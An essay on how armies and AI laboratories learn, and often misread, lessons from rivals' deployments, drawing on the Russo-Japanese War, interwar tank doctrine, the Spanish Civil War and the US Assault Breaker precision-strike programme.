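# How states and AI laboratories learn from rivals' AI deployments, and what they misread

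## What it means to learn from a rival's deployment

Armed forces learn about war partly from other people's wars. They send observers, read the winner's manuals, and buy or build their own versions of whatever seemed to work. Governments and AI companies now do much the same with artificial intelligence. When a foreign army uses AI to choose targets, or a competitor releases a new model, outsiders study what they can see, judge how strong the rival is, and often change their own plans. SCSP's *Adaptation War*, an American think-tank report on the fighting in Ukraine, describes a bloc of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea whose members pass such lessons to one another. But armies have repeatedly gathered accurate facts about a foreign war and drawn conclusions from them that failed in the next one.

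### The observers in Manchuria

The standard example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Japan and Russia fought over Manchuria and Korea with trenches, barbed wire, machine guns and quick-firing artillery, and every great power sent officers to watch. Philip Towle, in *Aspects of the Russo Japanese War*, writes that the British put more effort into observing it than into any earlier foreign campaign. They posted very senior officers to both sides and later produced three official histories. Japan was Britain's ally, the Boer War had badly shaken the British army's confidence, and staff colleges believed that anyone who studied a foreign war hard enough could learn its lessons.

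The observers of the Russo-Japanese War did their job well. Kenda's *Lessons Learned From the Use of the Machine Gun* (2005) quotes several of their reports. Lieutenant General Sir Ian Hamilton, the senior British officer with the Japanese, described a Japanese entrenchment with a single machine gun that held off five determined Russian attacks. Lieutenant Colonel A. L. Haldane reported that the Japanese had dragged two mountain guns to within rifle range of the enemy to destroy one machine gun. At Port Arthur, the Russian naval base, Captain C. A. L. Yate recorded that the Russians killed every member of a Japanese party that got past the wire on 203 Metre Hill under machine-gun fire from the flank. Jonathan Bailey, a historian and retired British general, reviewed this material in 2006 and concluded, according to a summary by the Modern War Institute at West Point, that the observers and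 journalists between them had spotted practically every tactical lesson.

Little of it changed how the British army meant to fight. Douglas Haig, who later commanded the British forces in France, concluded from Manchuria that a war of masses required mass tactics, and the infantry regulations of 1911 packed attacking troops to about one man per square yard. Kenda notes that in the same year the General Staff refused the army's own musketry school the light machine guns it had asked for, because the staff saw no tactical need for them, not because of cost. Most observers saw that cavalry charges achieved nothing in Manchuria, but blamed poor Russian and Japanese horsemen or unsuitable ground. Four observers reported that infantry on both sides had learned to spread out under fire. Conservative officers at home opposed this, and Towle finds that their view gradually won as the war receded.

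Artillery is the worst case. Younger British officers wanted the army to adopt indirect fire, in which guns shoot from behind cover at targets their crews cannot see. Colonel John Headlam did much to stop them. On 26 August 1914, at Le Cateau in northern France, Headlam, by then a brigadier general, placed five brigades of guns in the open, between 50 and 200 metres from the infantry's front line. Two battery commanders moved their guns into cover, and Headlam ordered them back. After eight hours of bombardment, the British had lost the battle. Headlam helped to modernise the army's gunnery in 1915. In his history of the Royal Artillery before the war, he wrote that indirect fire had been impractical before 1914.

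Robert Citino, writing for HistoryNet, calls it laughable to blame all this on stupid generals. Staff officers studied the reports closely and knew all about the firepower and the casualties, but they also knew that Japan had won. At Port Arthur the Japanese failed in one assault after another and lost some 90,000 men to fighting and disease before taking it. At Mukden they lost 75,000 more and won again. Citino argues that a diligent officer who read this in 1910 would conclude that victory goes to the side that keeps attacking and can bear the losses.

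This seems a more convincing account of why Europe's armies all took the offensive in 1914 than simple blindness. The officers had the facts, but they mistook the weakness of the Russian command for evidence that spirited attacks succeed. Citino himself observes that the Japanese attacks did not really force the Russians out; Russian commanders lost heart and left. Bailey likewise held that the Japanese succeeded only where Russian morale gave way, and Towle points to the heavy artillery that broke Port Arthur and the wide turning movements that won elsewhere.

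Roads to the Great War (2020), a history site, notes that soldiers argued for nearly ten years over the lessons of Manchuria without settling them, and that those lessons were far more obvious after 1918 than before 1914. The historian Michael Howard thought the worst losses of the First World War came from inexperience and the difficulty of combining fire with movement rather than from faulty doctrine. If so, learning the right lessons would have saved fewer lives than Bailey's account suggests.

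Selective reading does not always end badly. Captain Pakenham, a British naval observer, reported that Japanese gunners shot more accurately once their ships gave up central control of the guns. Admiral Sir John Fisher, who was then planning the battleship *Dreadnought*, accepted Pakenham's point that future battles would open at very long range, but ignored the rest and insisted on central control. His critics could fairly accuse him of picking what suited him, but he was right, since all effective naval gunnery in the First World War used central control.

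### Four steps

Learning from a rival, then, involves more than looking. It runs through four steps:

1. An outsider sees some evidence of what the rival has done.
2. The outsider explains why it worked.
3. From the explanation, the outsider estimates what the rival can do, including things it has not yet shown.
4. The outsider changes its own forces or its own precautions.

Evidence can be lost before anyone interprets it. General Sir Montagu Gerard observed the Russo-Japanese War from the Russian side, and Towle judges that he had more foresight than many of his colleagues. But Gerard died during the campaign, and nobody published his reports. According to the Modern War Institute, the United States War Department issued neither an official history nor a summary of lessons from the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, and American officers, who had debated the Russo-Japanese War at length, gave those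 wars little attention.

Explanations of military success go wrong in predictable ways. Tuck (2023), a British scholar of land warfare, argues that soldiers explain surprising victories by saying that the winner had grasped a new way of fighting while the loser clung to the old one. They did this after the fall of France in 1940 and after the 1991 Gulf War. Other observers draw lessons that confirm what they already believed. The Modern War Institute's *Learning the Wrong Lessons* makes this criticism of the lessons drawn from the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh.

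Western observers underestimated Japan before the Russo-Japanese War and overestimated it afterwards. Before the fighting, Sir Donald Mackenzie Wallace, the best-known British commentator on Russia, expected the Russians to win with ease. Afterwards, Western writers described a nation of warriors ready to give up everything for victory. Another paper in *Aspects of the Russo Japanese War* argues that Japan's own army leaders had a much humbler view of their forces, and that they may have kept foreign observers at a distance to hide how weak and uncertain they were.

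Acting on an estimate takes longer than forming one. SCSP finds that Western forces still have a gap between recognising a problem and getting a solution to soldiers.

### Copying, answering and being able to

A military force's *doctrine* is its official account of how it will fight, which shapes training and equipment; the British infantry regulations of 1911 are an example. A *capability* is what a force or an AI system can do, whether or not anyone outside has seen it. A company that has trained a powerful model and kept it private still has a capability. *Deployment* means putting a system into real use, where outsiders can observe some of its effects, as when the company puts that model on sale.

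The two main responses to a rival's success are *emulation* and *offset*. Emulation is copying a foreign military's or developer's methods because they appear to have succeeded. In the mid-nineteenth century every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph. The Prussians were the first to combine them to move and concentrate armies quickly, and other armies then reorganised to do the same. Offset is answering a rival's strength with a different capability. Most countries that worry about American aircraft carriers have bought submarines and anti-ship missiles rather than trying to build carriers of their own.

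The American international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that competing states imitate the most successful power among them, especially its weapons and methods of war. Because no higher authority protects a state that falls behind, each has good reason to copy the sources of the leading power's strength, and the armed forces of the great powers become more alike.

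Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, accepts that rivals feel pressure to respond to an innovation but doubts that they can all copy it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that a state needs money for the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to use it. He calls this combination of money, skills and organisational freedom *adoption capacity*. Innovations make different demands on it, according to a review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require fairly little change in how an army works. The obstacle to suicide bombing was organisational, and older groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did. Carrier warfare is both expensive and organisationally difficult, so most navies stopped competing, relied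 on the United States for protection or looked for other ways to offset the advantage of carriers.

The Royal Navy had the money and knowledge to build the first aircraft carriers, but its admirals were committed to the battleship and saw carrier aircraft mainly as spotters for its guns. The United States and Japan, which were less committed to battleships, saw that a carrier could strike by itself. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier operations and failed. Horowitz, who recounts this history in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), acknowledges a weakness in arguments from organisational culture: it can be hard to tell whether an organisation is able to adopt something until it has tried. He also cites Theo Farrell's research on the Irish Army after independence as a warning that weak forces often copy the form of stronger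 ones even when it does them no good.

A rival's success can also lead a state to make a *safety trade-off*, which means accepting more risk from its own systems in return for speed or performance. Horowitz gives an example in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a podcast interview. A nuclear state that doubts enough of its weapons would survive an attack to let it strike back sees an adversary fighting at machine speed, and fears that the adversary could kill its leaders before they gave an order. It may then decide to launch on warning, or to give lower commanders the authority to launch in advance. Either choice makes a nuclear war by mistake more likely, and the state would be making it because of a belief about the adversary's speed. Horowitz worries more about North Korea here than about the United States, though he concedes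 that he has no idea what North Korea thinks.

### How AI differs from tanks and missiles

A foreign officer in 1905 could count machine guns, but AI is software, and much of what matters in it can't be seen from outside. Horowitz's 2018 article gives the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone flown remotely by a pilot, which would look the same if an algorithm flew it. An arms treaty once banned one of two Soviet missiles that had identical first stages, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that a model gives off no comparable signal. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, contrasts missile silos, which are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, with a biotechnology plant's fermenter, which may be making beer, vaccines or a weapon. He places the big computing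 clusters that train AI somewhere in between.

A developer can also replace a model within weeks, so even a careful estimate may describe a system already retired. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that even without a replacement, modern AI systems can behave differently on new inputs and can drift after deployment.

Companies build most AI. Frontier laboratories, the companies that make the most capable general models, study a competitor's release, guess how the competitor achieved it, and decide whether to match it, much as states do. Several now also supply the military. OpenAI works with Anduril, Microsoft with Palantir, and Meta with Lockheed Martin. In a 2018 article, Horowitz predicted that technology with a commercial market would spread faster than purely military technology, because profit gives firms everywhere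 a reason to imitate it. Training an advanced model takes a lot of computing hardware, but running the finished model takes far less. Horowitz made an exception for uses with no civilian counterpart, such as software that manages a whole battle, which rivals may find much harder to copy.

A state that learns from a rival's deployment still needs the capacity to adopt the technology. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the United States would have to redesign its doctrine, force structure, training and supply to get the full effect of autonomous drones, and that software-only tools also run into institutional inertia. An army that obtains a rival's model might still be years from fighting as the rival does.

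Outsiders have six main kinds of evidence. Combat results show what a force hit, but seldom how much AI contributed. Official statements give numbers that outsiders cannot easily check. For example, War on the Rocks reports the Pentagon's figure of 13,000 strikes in 38 days for its campaign against Iran, a war the Chinese military has since studied. Purchasing records show what an army has ordered, which may differ from what its units can use. Anyone can try a public model, but its maker may hold a better one back. Test scores allow comparison between models, but CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* argues that ordinary software measures miss military value, and that armies should test these systems as they would test junior staff officers, on whether they grasp a commander's intent. Data centres are the easiest to find, because they are large buildings that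 need power and cooling. Daley notes that the same cluster may serve research, commercial products and military programmes, and that better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so even an exact count of the hardware would not show how strong the models are.

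## The same evidence, different doctrines: tanks between the world wars

In 1918 the tank was a slow machine that helped infantry across barbed wire and trenches. After the war it was still unclear whether tanks could do more, such as break through a front and keep going. The British Army ran trials to find out in the 1920s, and Vardi (2008), in *The Enigma of German Operational Theory*, considers it the most advanced of the major armies in testing armoured forces until the early 1930s. Officers from Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States followed the British trials, and their armies then built tank forces that differed from Britain's and from one another's.

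### The British experiments

In the summer of 1927 the War Office assembled the Experimental Mechanized Force on Salisbury Plain, an army training ground in southern England. It combined a battalion of medium tanks with a battalion of armoured cars and tiny one- and two-man tanks, supported by machine-gunners in lorries and half-tracks, tractor-drawn artillery, a company of engineers and aircraft. In the closing exercises the force came off better against an infantry division with cavalry attached, largely because its vehicles reached the important ground before men on foot could. But the vehicles moved at such different speeds that the columns straggled, and the fast units spent much of their time waiting for the slow ones.

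The trials continued in 1928, and then the War Office dispersed the force. Later experiments were narrower. In 1931 Brigadier Charles Broad commanded an all-tank brigade and taught it to manoeuvre on radio orders. The tank brigade became permanent under Percy Hobart, and in September 1934 the army paired it with a motorised infantry brigade for a mock raid behind an infantry division. General Sir John Burnett-Stuart, who directed the exercise, set conditions that favoured the defenders. The raiders did badly, which weakened the case for a mixed mechanised division.

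A visitor's conclusions therefore depended on the year of the visit. In 1927, a motorized force of tanks, artillery and infantry won. In 1931, a mass of tanks performed impressively on its own, and in 1934 a mixed force seemed to fail.

Umpires decided the losses in these mock battles, so none of them could show how the tanks would stand up to gunfire. According to HistoryNet, the British had only a handful of twenty-ton tanks in the 1920s, which moved at less than ten miles an hour. To keep its tank battalions going until something better came along, the army gave them lighter tanks, weighing at most thirteen tons, that could do twenty miles an hour or more on roads but had thin armour and weak guns. HistoryNet likens the battalions to the mounted brigades that fought at Beersheba, in Palestine, in 1917. The lack of a test under fire mattered because these tanks had little to offer besides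 speed, the quality that exercises displayed best.

The US Army quickly copied the idea, assembling its own mechanised force in 1928, mostly from worn-out wartime vehicles. In 1931 General Douglas MacArthur, the chief of staff, broke up that force's successor and told each branch to mechanise itself. The Soviet Union bought British tanks, developed a Vickers design into its own T-26, and formed its first mechanised corps in 1932.

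German staff officers, who had no tanks at home, wrote long surveys. One from early 1931 ran to fifteen pages with photographs and took some of its facts from the *Daily Telegraph*. Another spent thirty-two pages on the British tank manoeuvres of summer 1932. According to Vardi, Wilhelm Adam, then head of the German general staff, opened his analysis of those manoeuvres by remarking that they had fairly little relevance for Germany. British training had until then been based on the experience of the World War, but Adam noticed that the army's colonial missions were again taking first place, while his own staff students were working on a war with Poland. Adam had asked what the British were training for before he asked whether their methods worked, which few of the observers in Manchuria had done.

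### What the Germans already believed

The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to own tanks, and before 1933 its army gained its only practical experience with them at a secret school in Kazan, in Soviet Russia. But the army did have a method of attack from the spring offensives of 1918. Its assault troops had worked in small groups with light machine guns and mortars, kept close to a short, violent bombardment, and bypassed strongpoints instead of storming them. They broke lines that had held for years, but slowed down as they outran their guns and supplies on foot and the defenders brought up reserves by rail faster than the attackers could walk.

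German officers came to see the tank as a remedy for an old problem. A corps headquarters wrote in January 1938 that large attacks often broke into the enemy's position but then moved so slowly that the defender had time to react. Tanks would help the attackers break in too fast and too deep for the defender to close the gap.

The staff papers from the mid-1930s that Vardi reconstructs show how firmly this older thinking held. After a staff exercise in June 1935, Ludwig Beck, chief of the general staff from 1933 to 1938, concluded that infantry divisions should command the opening assault, with the armoured divisions, or at least their leading tanks, serving under them. He thought this was the only way to coordinate the tanks' movements with the artillery's targets, the smoke screens and the infantry's advance. Once the front was open, the armoured divisions could operate on their own. Soldiers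 use the term *combined arms* for attacks in which tanks, infantry, artillery and engineers fight together so that each covers the others' weaknesses.

Some post-war writers portrayed Beck as a conservative who did not understand tanks. Vardi disagrees, and her quotations support her. He was willing to give tanks independent tasks, and in the winter of 1935–36 he reopened the question of how to strengthen the army's offensive power. But he wanted to use tanks to surround the enemy's main force and destroy it quickly, which had been German officers' aim since the nineteenth century. In October 1936 a general staff section again called the infantry the principal arm. Even the corps headquarters that thought it wrong to tie tanks to a marching pace added that a battle is won only when the infantry is victorious.

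Money and industrial capacity also limited German motorisation. By October 1936, factories had often delivered less than half the tanks the army had ordered. Friedrich Fromm, who ran the General Army Office and disliked armoured warfare, warned that the civilian economy could never supply enough vehicles on mobilisation to motorise the infantry divisions. The staff therefore had to plan for motorised divisions that would keep some horse-drawn battalions.

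### How much came from Britain?

Historians disagree about how much the British example influenced German tank doctrine. Azar Gat, an Israeli military historian, thinks its influence was large. He cites a 1927 memorandum in which Werner von Fritsch, later commander-in-chief of the German army, predicted that fast tanks would probably become the decisive offensive weapon and would work best in independent units such as tank brigades. German intelligence officers reported on British trials, and the army's weekly paper, the *Militär-Wochenblatt*, printed translations of British writers. Gat also sees British influence in the German decision to gather tanks in armoured divisions with their own role, while the Soviets were dividing theirs among three kinds of unit.

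Vardi puts less weight on British influence, partly because the two most cited witnesses are Heinz Guderian, the German tank general, and Basil Liddell Hart, the British military writer. Liddell Hart interviewed captured German generals after 1945 and reworked their testimony to enlarge his own role. Vardi adds that the German archives hold many reports on other countries' tanks, and that historians looking for British influence may have neglected them, especially those on Soviet tanks. She also objects to treating the opinions of a few tank specialists as the doctrine of a whole army.

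Her deepest objection is that the British and the Germans wanted tanks for different purposes. British theorists hoped that fast tanks would paralyse the enemy by wrecking his headquarters and communications, his "nervous system", while German officers wanted to encircle his troops and destroy them. When Fritsch wrote that tanks would be decisive, he may not have meant what a British reader would have understood by the word.

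Vardi makes the stronger case on the army's general doctrine, because her papers come from the staff sections that decided what the army would buy and how it would fight. Her case is weaker on organisation. Germany raised its first three armoured divisions in October 1935, and nothing in the tactics of 1918 called for a division with tanks at its centre. Each had a tank brigade, a brigade of motorised riflemen, and its own artillery, engineers and anti-tank guns. This was much closer to the British force of 1927 than anything the British took to war in 1939. The most likely reconciliation is that the Germans took the shape of the formation from abroad and used it for the kind of battle they already wanted. Vardi partly allows for this when she says that admirers of British ideas "Germanised" them.

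### Britain's tank brigades in the desert

Britain had tested a mixed force first, but when war broke out its armoured divisions centred on two brigades of tanks, with a small support group of infantry and guns. Kuo (2022), in *Dangerous Changes*, uses this history to challenge the assumption that innovation makes armed forces better. He argues that innovation can also damage them, and is most likely to do so when a state is overextended, with more commitments than it can pay for. Such a state strips its existing forces to fund a new capability before it has clear evidence that it works.

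Kuo explains the mechanism at greater length in his dissertation, *Military Magic*. As commitments grow and budgets shrink, senior officers have a reason to gamble on something radically new, because the old methods clearly cannot meet all their commitments. They fund it by cutting older capabilities. The resulting force is very good at one thing, but that is not enough for its missions, and it is exposed wherever the old capabilities used to protect it. Soldiers then have to relearn the older methods in combat. Kuo compares British and German armour between 1919 and 1939, and then the two armies' performance in the North African desert from 1940 to 1942. He also tests the theory on American air power before the Korean War and on the US Army's reorganisations of its divisions in the 1950s and early 1960s.

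Interwar Britain fits the description of an overextended state, because it had an empire to garrison and its governments kept the army short of money. Tuck, summarising Kuo's argument, writes that under these conditions the British adopted the internal combustion engine, created the Experimental Mechanized Force, ran inventive exercises and wrote a doctrine of manoeuvre. By any ordinary measure the army was highly innovative, but it relied too much on tanks and neglected the cooperation between arms that had won battles in 1918.

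Fighting in the desert exposed the weakness. In June 1941 the British lost about ninety tanks in three days of an offensive called Battleaxe, many of them to concealed anti-tank guns. In November, at Bir el Gubi in Libya, the 22nd Armoured Brigade charged dug-in Italian guns with very little infantry or artillery and lost dozens more. German commanders regularly drew British tanks onto a screen of anti-tank guns and then counter-attacked. In 1942 the British began to replace one of the two tank brigades in each armoured division with an infantry brigade, which is the kind of relearning that Kuo's theory predicts.

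Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, attributes the defeats instead to too little experiment. The British stopped exercising large tank formations, so they had no experience of handling newer and faster tanks in the field, and they never practised with aircraft. The site also notes that the force Britain sent to France in 1939 was entirely motorised but had only one tank brigade and some armoured cavalry. An army that had staked everything on the tank would surely have sent more. Kuo's argument is strongest when confined to the make-up of the armoured formations, where British officers did strip out the other arms, and is too sweeping as an account of the whole army.

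The comparison with Germany is also difficult because the two countries differed in both money and beliefs. After 1933 the German army's budget grew every year, so it had less need to take resources from old capabilities to build new ones. But it did face the same choice on a smaller scale. In December 1935 Beck noted that, with the army limited to thirty-six divisions, he could create more armoured divisions only by sacrificing infantry divisions. He decided that any new ones would have to be added on top of the planned total. For Vardi this was the natural decision of an officer who believed that infantry won battles. Kuo would point out that a growing army could more easily refuse the sacrifice. Two countries are too few to show whether money or beliefs mattered more, though Beck's papers do make clear that he considered cutting the infantry and decided against it.

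### Spain as a testing ground

In July 1936 part of the Spanish army rebelled against the Republic, giving armies that had been arguing over exercises a real war to study. Germany and Italy sent men, tanks and aircraft to General Franco's Nationalists, while the Soviet Union armed the Republic and provided tank crews. Britain, France and the United States stayed out. Searle, in *Ideology and Total War*, distinguishes the participants, who could learn at first hand, from the observers, who had to work from a distance.

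Hermann Göring, who commanded the German air force, testified after the war that he had continuously sent new men to Spain so that they could gain experience. An American attaché in Berlin reported that the Germans guarded all information on combat in Spain as a state secret.

On 30 March 1939, as the Spanish Civil War was ending, the German army high command finished a secret report on its lessons and made 125 copies. The English text in Tank Archives' *German Experience in the Spanish Civil War* (2014) was translated from a Russian version, and German-speaking readers dispute some of its lines, but the main findings remain intact. According to the report, both sides used tanks little, in groups of fewer than fifty, without proper artillery support or trained infantry. Soviet tanks broke away from the Republican infantry, and Nationalist soldiers destroyed them with hand grenades and bottles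 of burning liquid. The light German tanks, armed only with machine guns, were helpless against the cannon-armed Soviet T-26 except at very short range.

German officers didn't conclude from this that massed tanks had failed, since nobody in Spain had tried them. For defence, the report recommends one anti-tank gun every 200 metres, but adds that this suits the small numbers of tanks seen in Spain and would not stop a massed attack. It attributes to foreign opinion the view that tanks succeed when they attack suddenly, in large numbers and with artillery support. The German army had already held this view before the war began.

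Their scepticism was justified, because a few dozen tanks in rough country, beside infantry who had never trained with them, are a poor test of an armoured division. But it was also convenient, since it left German doctrine unchanged. The same habit of favouring convenient conclusions had misled the Japanese army's admirers after 1905. Armies did not always change their equipment even when they drew the correct lesson. The Germans knew by 1939 that their machine-gun tanks could not fight better-armed ones, but they still took more than a thousand of them into Poland that September because their factories had not built enough better tanks.

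Britain had far less information. In early August 1936 British intelligence officers admitted that contradictory newspaper reports were their chief source, and one of them summed up the war as "Rebel v. Rabble". In January 1937 the War Office called its figures for numbers, armament and morale largely guesswork. The Foreign Office opposed sending a military representative to Franco's army, and the Spanish government snubbed the assistant attaché at Valencia. Major C. A. de Linde, who was stationed in Paris, visited the Nationalist front for about two weeks in 1938. The War Office also used travellers, who were often firmly anti-Communist, and officers with no intelligence training, one of whom was paid ten pounds.

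When these men saw something go wrong, they tended to blame the Spaniards. A visiting member of parliament, Wing-Commander A. James, thought that "the Spanish national temperament" caused Franco's troops to repeat their mistakes. Major Edward Mahoney of the Irish Guards wrote in November 1938 that the Spanish soldier did best in defence because it spared him the trouble of thinking. An attaché's report the next month blamed the climate, which supposedly swung the Spaniard from despair to over-confidence. Searle finds that this readiness to dismiss the Spanish as inferior soldiers led British officers to ignore important lessons.

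Explaining events by national character misleads an outsider at the second of the four steps, deciding why something happened. A British officer who believed that tank attacks had failed because the men were Spanish had no reason to ask whether his own would fail. But according to the German report, many of the tanks that left their infantry behind had Soviet crews. British crews did much the same in the desert in 1941.

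More access did not guarantee better forecasts. Mahoney judged in his November report that the Republic could probably hold out indefinitely if its supply of war material did not fall, and that only political disunity or starvation would end the war. The German ambassador to Franco's government, who was much better placed to judge, also saw no military decision in the foreseeable future that October. Franco's army overran Catalonia early in 1939, and the Republic collapsed in March amid a revolt among its own defenders, so Mahoney was partly right about how the war would end.

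British officials did better with air warfare. A special committee studied it in detail, and by the end of the Spanish Civil War its members had good technical and tactical information from Spain and China on bombing, attacks on ships and support for troops. The British public and government feared German bombers far more than German tanks, and looked harder for evidence about the bombers.

*U.S. Army Attaches and the Spanish Civil War, 1936-1939* (Juntunen, 1990) describes an American system in which thirty-two officers covered forty-six countries. The officers were able, but none received formal training in intelligence, and at the larger embassies an attaché practically needed a private income. Colonel Stephen Fuqua, the attaché in Spain, made at least twenty-five trips to observe the war. He reported troop movements and casualties but very little about which weapons the armies used or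 how well they worked. The War Department refused his request to join one of the armies as an observer because it feared "embarrassing incidents" and because his reports so far had been of little importance. His assistant for aviation, Captain Townsend Griffiss, talked to Soviet pilots and Spanish mechanics and sent back clear technical accounts. Juntunen concludes that the US Army had enough information to see how European weapons were developing, so a lack of information cannot excuse what the army failed to do.

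That is a fair verdict on the American files taken together, but Britain's case is more mixed. British officers lacked facts about ground combat for most of the war, and then explained away some of those they had.

### Why the Red Army broke up its tank corps

Searle records a broad consensus that the Germans learned the main lessons of the Spanish Civil War, while the Soviets learned the wrong ones and nearly lost everything in 1941. He thinks historians have oversimplified the Spanish war's influence on military debate, however. The best-known evidence against the Soviets is their treatment of the tank corps. In the early 1930s, Soviet officers led by Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky had developed a doctrine of *deep battle*, in which infantry, artillery, aircraft and different groups of tanks would strike the whole depth of an enemy's defences at once, and large mechanised formations would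 advance through the gap. In November 1939 the Red Army's Main Military Council ordered the break-up of its tank corps, the largest of those formations.

The critics could point to failures in Spain. In October 1936, at Seseña near Madrid, fifteen T-26s drove through the Nationalist lines, but the infantry did not follow. A year later, at Fuentes de Ebro, the Republic sent about fifty fast Soviet tanks forward with infantrymen riding on them, and lost more than a third of the tanks. Dmitry Pavlov, who had commanded Soviet tanks in Spain, took charge of the Red Army's armoured directorate in late 1937 and argued against large independent tank formations.

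But the tank corps outlived the Spanish war by more than half a year, and two other causes contributed at least as much to their end. The first was the purge that followed Stalin's execution of Tukhachevsky in June 1937. It killed or imprisoned many of the officers who understood deep battle and could have commanded a corps, and it became dangerous to defend the doctrine of a man shot for treason. The second was the Soviet invasion of eastern Poland in September 1939, in which two tank corps ran short of fuel, jammed the roads and proved very hard to control. A commission reviewing the army's organisation that summer had been willing to keep the corps in a reduced form, and the order to disband them came only after the invasion.

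The council also had contrary evidence. In August 1939 Georgy Zhukov had massed tanks, infantry and aircraft to encircle a Japanese force at Khalkhin Gol, in Mongolia. But he had used tank brigades, so a sceptic could admire the victory and still conclude that the army did not need tank corps. The war in Spain had given the corps' opponents arguments and a persuasive advocate, the purge had silenced the corps' defenders, and the muddle in Poland decided the question. The Soviets did draw one sound lesson from Spain. After seeing small anti-tank guns wreck the T-26, they designed the much better protected T-34.

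Of the three armies, Germany's read foreign evidence most selectively and fared best in 1940. Its officers kept whatever supported the kind of battle they already wanted to fight, and a growing budget let them add tanks without giving up their other forces. Britain's scattered garrisons and small budgets left tank development to enthusiasts, whose brigades performed well in umpired exercises. Most of the Soviet officers who could have explained why the tank attacks in Spain failed were dead or afraid to speak.

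In the summer of 1940, after German armoured divisions had beaten France in six weeks, the Red Army began to form mechanised corps again. The new corps were larger than the old ones, each with about a thousand tanks on paper, and in early 1941 the army ordered some twenty more. This expansion far exceeded its *adoption capacity*. When Germany invaded in June 1941, most of the new corps lacked much of their equipment, and their commanders had had only months to learn how to use them.

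## Reacting to weapons not yet used: the Soviet Union and precision strike

In the late 1970s Soviet officers tried to draw lessons from weapons that no army had yet used together in battle, whereas in 1940 the Red Army had been reacting to a victory it had just seen. The United States was developing these weapons to destroy Soviet tanks far behind the front.

An outsider studying weapons that a rival has not yet used can read the rival's military journals and budget testimony, follow its weapons tests and watch its exercises, but it has no wartime results to explain. The observers in Manchuria asked why Japan had won, whereas the Soviet General Staff, which planned the country's wars and developed its military theory, had to forecast what the American weapons would do and whether they would work at all.

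### The second wave

The American weapons were a response to a Soviet plan of attack, which the Israeli strategy scholar Dima Adamsky describes in *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, a chapter of his book *The Culture of Military Innovation*. In the 1960s Soviet planners needed their troops to spread out so that NATO could not destroy them with nuclear weapons, but also to mass in order to break through NATO's line. They therefore placed their forces in *echelons*, waves positioned one behind another and extending deep into the rear. The first wave would get too close to NATO's troops for NATO to use its short-range nuclear weapons, and the later waves would drive through the gaps.

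By the mid-1970s American commanders doubted that NATO could stop such an attack without nuclear weapons. The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 had alarmed them further. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003) reports that the two sides lost more tanks and artillery in eighteen days than the US Army kept in Europe.

William Perry, who ran research and engineering at the Pentagon in the late 1970s, chose to *offset* the Soviet Union's far greater production of tanks and missiles rather than compete "tank for tank, missile for missile." In 1978 he told Congress that he aimed to see every important target on the battlefield at any time, hit any target American forces could see, and destroy any target they could hit. This combination of distant sensors and guided weapons is called *precision strike*.

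Two doctrines developed around it. AirLand Battle, which the US Army released in 1982, called for attacks on the second wave with long-range guided fire and ground offensives. General Donn Starry, its main author, expected his troops to hold the first wave while deep strikes disrupted the second, which would give American leaders time to authorise battlefield nuclear weapons. NATO's own version, Follow-on Forces Attack, went to the alliance's Military Committee in October 1981. It relied on conventional munitions and was more defensive. The difference mattered little to Soviet staff officers, because they expected either doctrine to wreck their second wave.

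### Assault Breaker

In May 1978 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, agreed to fund a programme called Assault Breaker, to find out whether the parts of a deep attack could work together. The idea was about three years old. Leland Strom, a radar specialist at the agency, had proposed treating a column of tanks as air defenders treat a bomber, with one radar tracking the target and guiding a missile to it. An attack would have four stages:

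1. An airborne radar called Pave Mover, flying well back from the front, picks out vehicles moving behind enemy lines.
2. A control centre combines the radar picture with other intelligence and chooses a target.
3. A missile flies towards the target on its own guidance, and the radar sends it corrections on the way because the tanks have moved.
4. Over the column, the missile releases small bombs called submunitions, each with a sensor that searches for a tank.

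General Dynamics built a submunition that flew into the tank, while Avco's rival design, Skeet, fired a metal slug down at it from about a hundred metres. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reported in 1981 that Pentagon officials believed Assault Breaker could, within hours, destroy enough vehicles in the Warsaw Pact's reinforcement divisions to keep them from exploiting a breakthrough. The preliminary cost estimate was $5.3 billion.

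Robert Fossum, the DARPA director who approved the money, worried that the system was fragile because it linked many devices that nobody had tried in combat. The tests did not settle this. Submunitions with millimetre-wave radar seekers failed their free-fall trials, and DARPA dropped them in 1980. In the final series, at White Sands in New Mexico in late 1982, five General Dynamics submunitions made direct hits on five separate tanks after several failures. But the tanks were standing still, and a ground radar replaced the airborne one. The Skeets hit nothing. Van Atta and colleagues think these results were enough to convince technologists but less likely to persuade officers who might have to fight with the system. In 1981 General Donald Keith, the army's head of research, had already warned Congress that engineers still had to shrink the submunition's sensor and warhead to fit inside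 a missile.

The armed services never fielded the complete system. They took over its parts, mostly years later.

| Part of Assault Breaker | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Pave Mover radar | The JSTARS radar aircraft, which first flew with its radar in 1988 and could not send corrections to missiles in flight |
| Ground-launched missile | The army's ATACMS missile, in service from 1990 with a warhead for people and unarmoured equipment |
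| Tank-hunting submunitions for the missile | A successor called BAT, which reached the army in small numbers from 2002; the Pentagon cancelled it in 2003 |
| Skeet | The air force's Sensor Fuzed Weapon, which aircraft drop and which arrived after the Cold War |
| Air-launched missile | A stealthy cruise missile that the Pentagon cancelled after its unit cost rose from $728,000 to more than $2 million |

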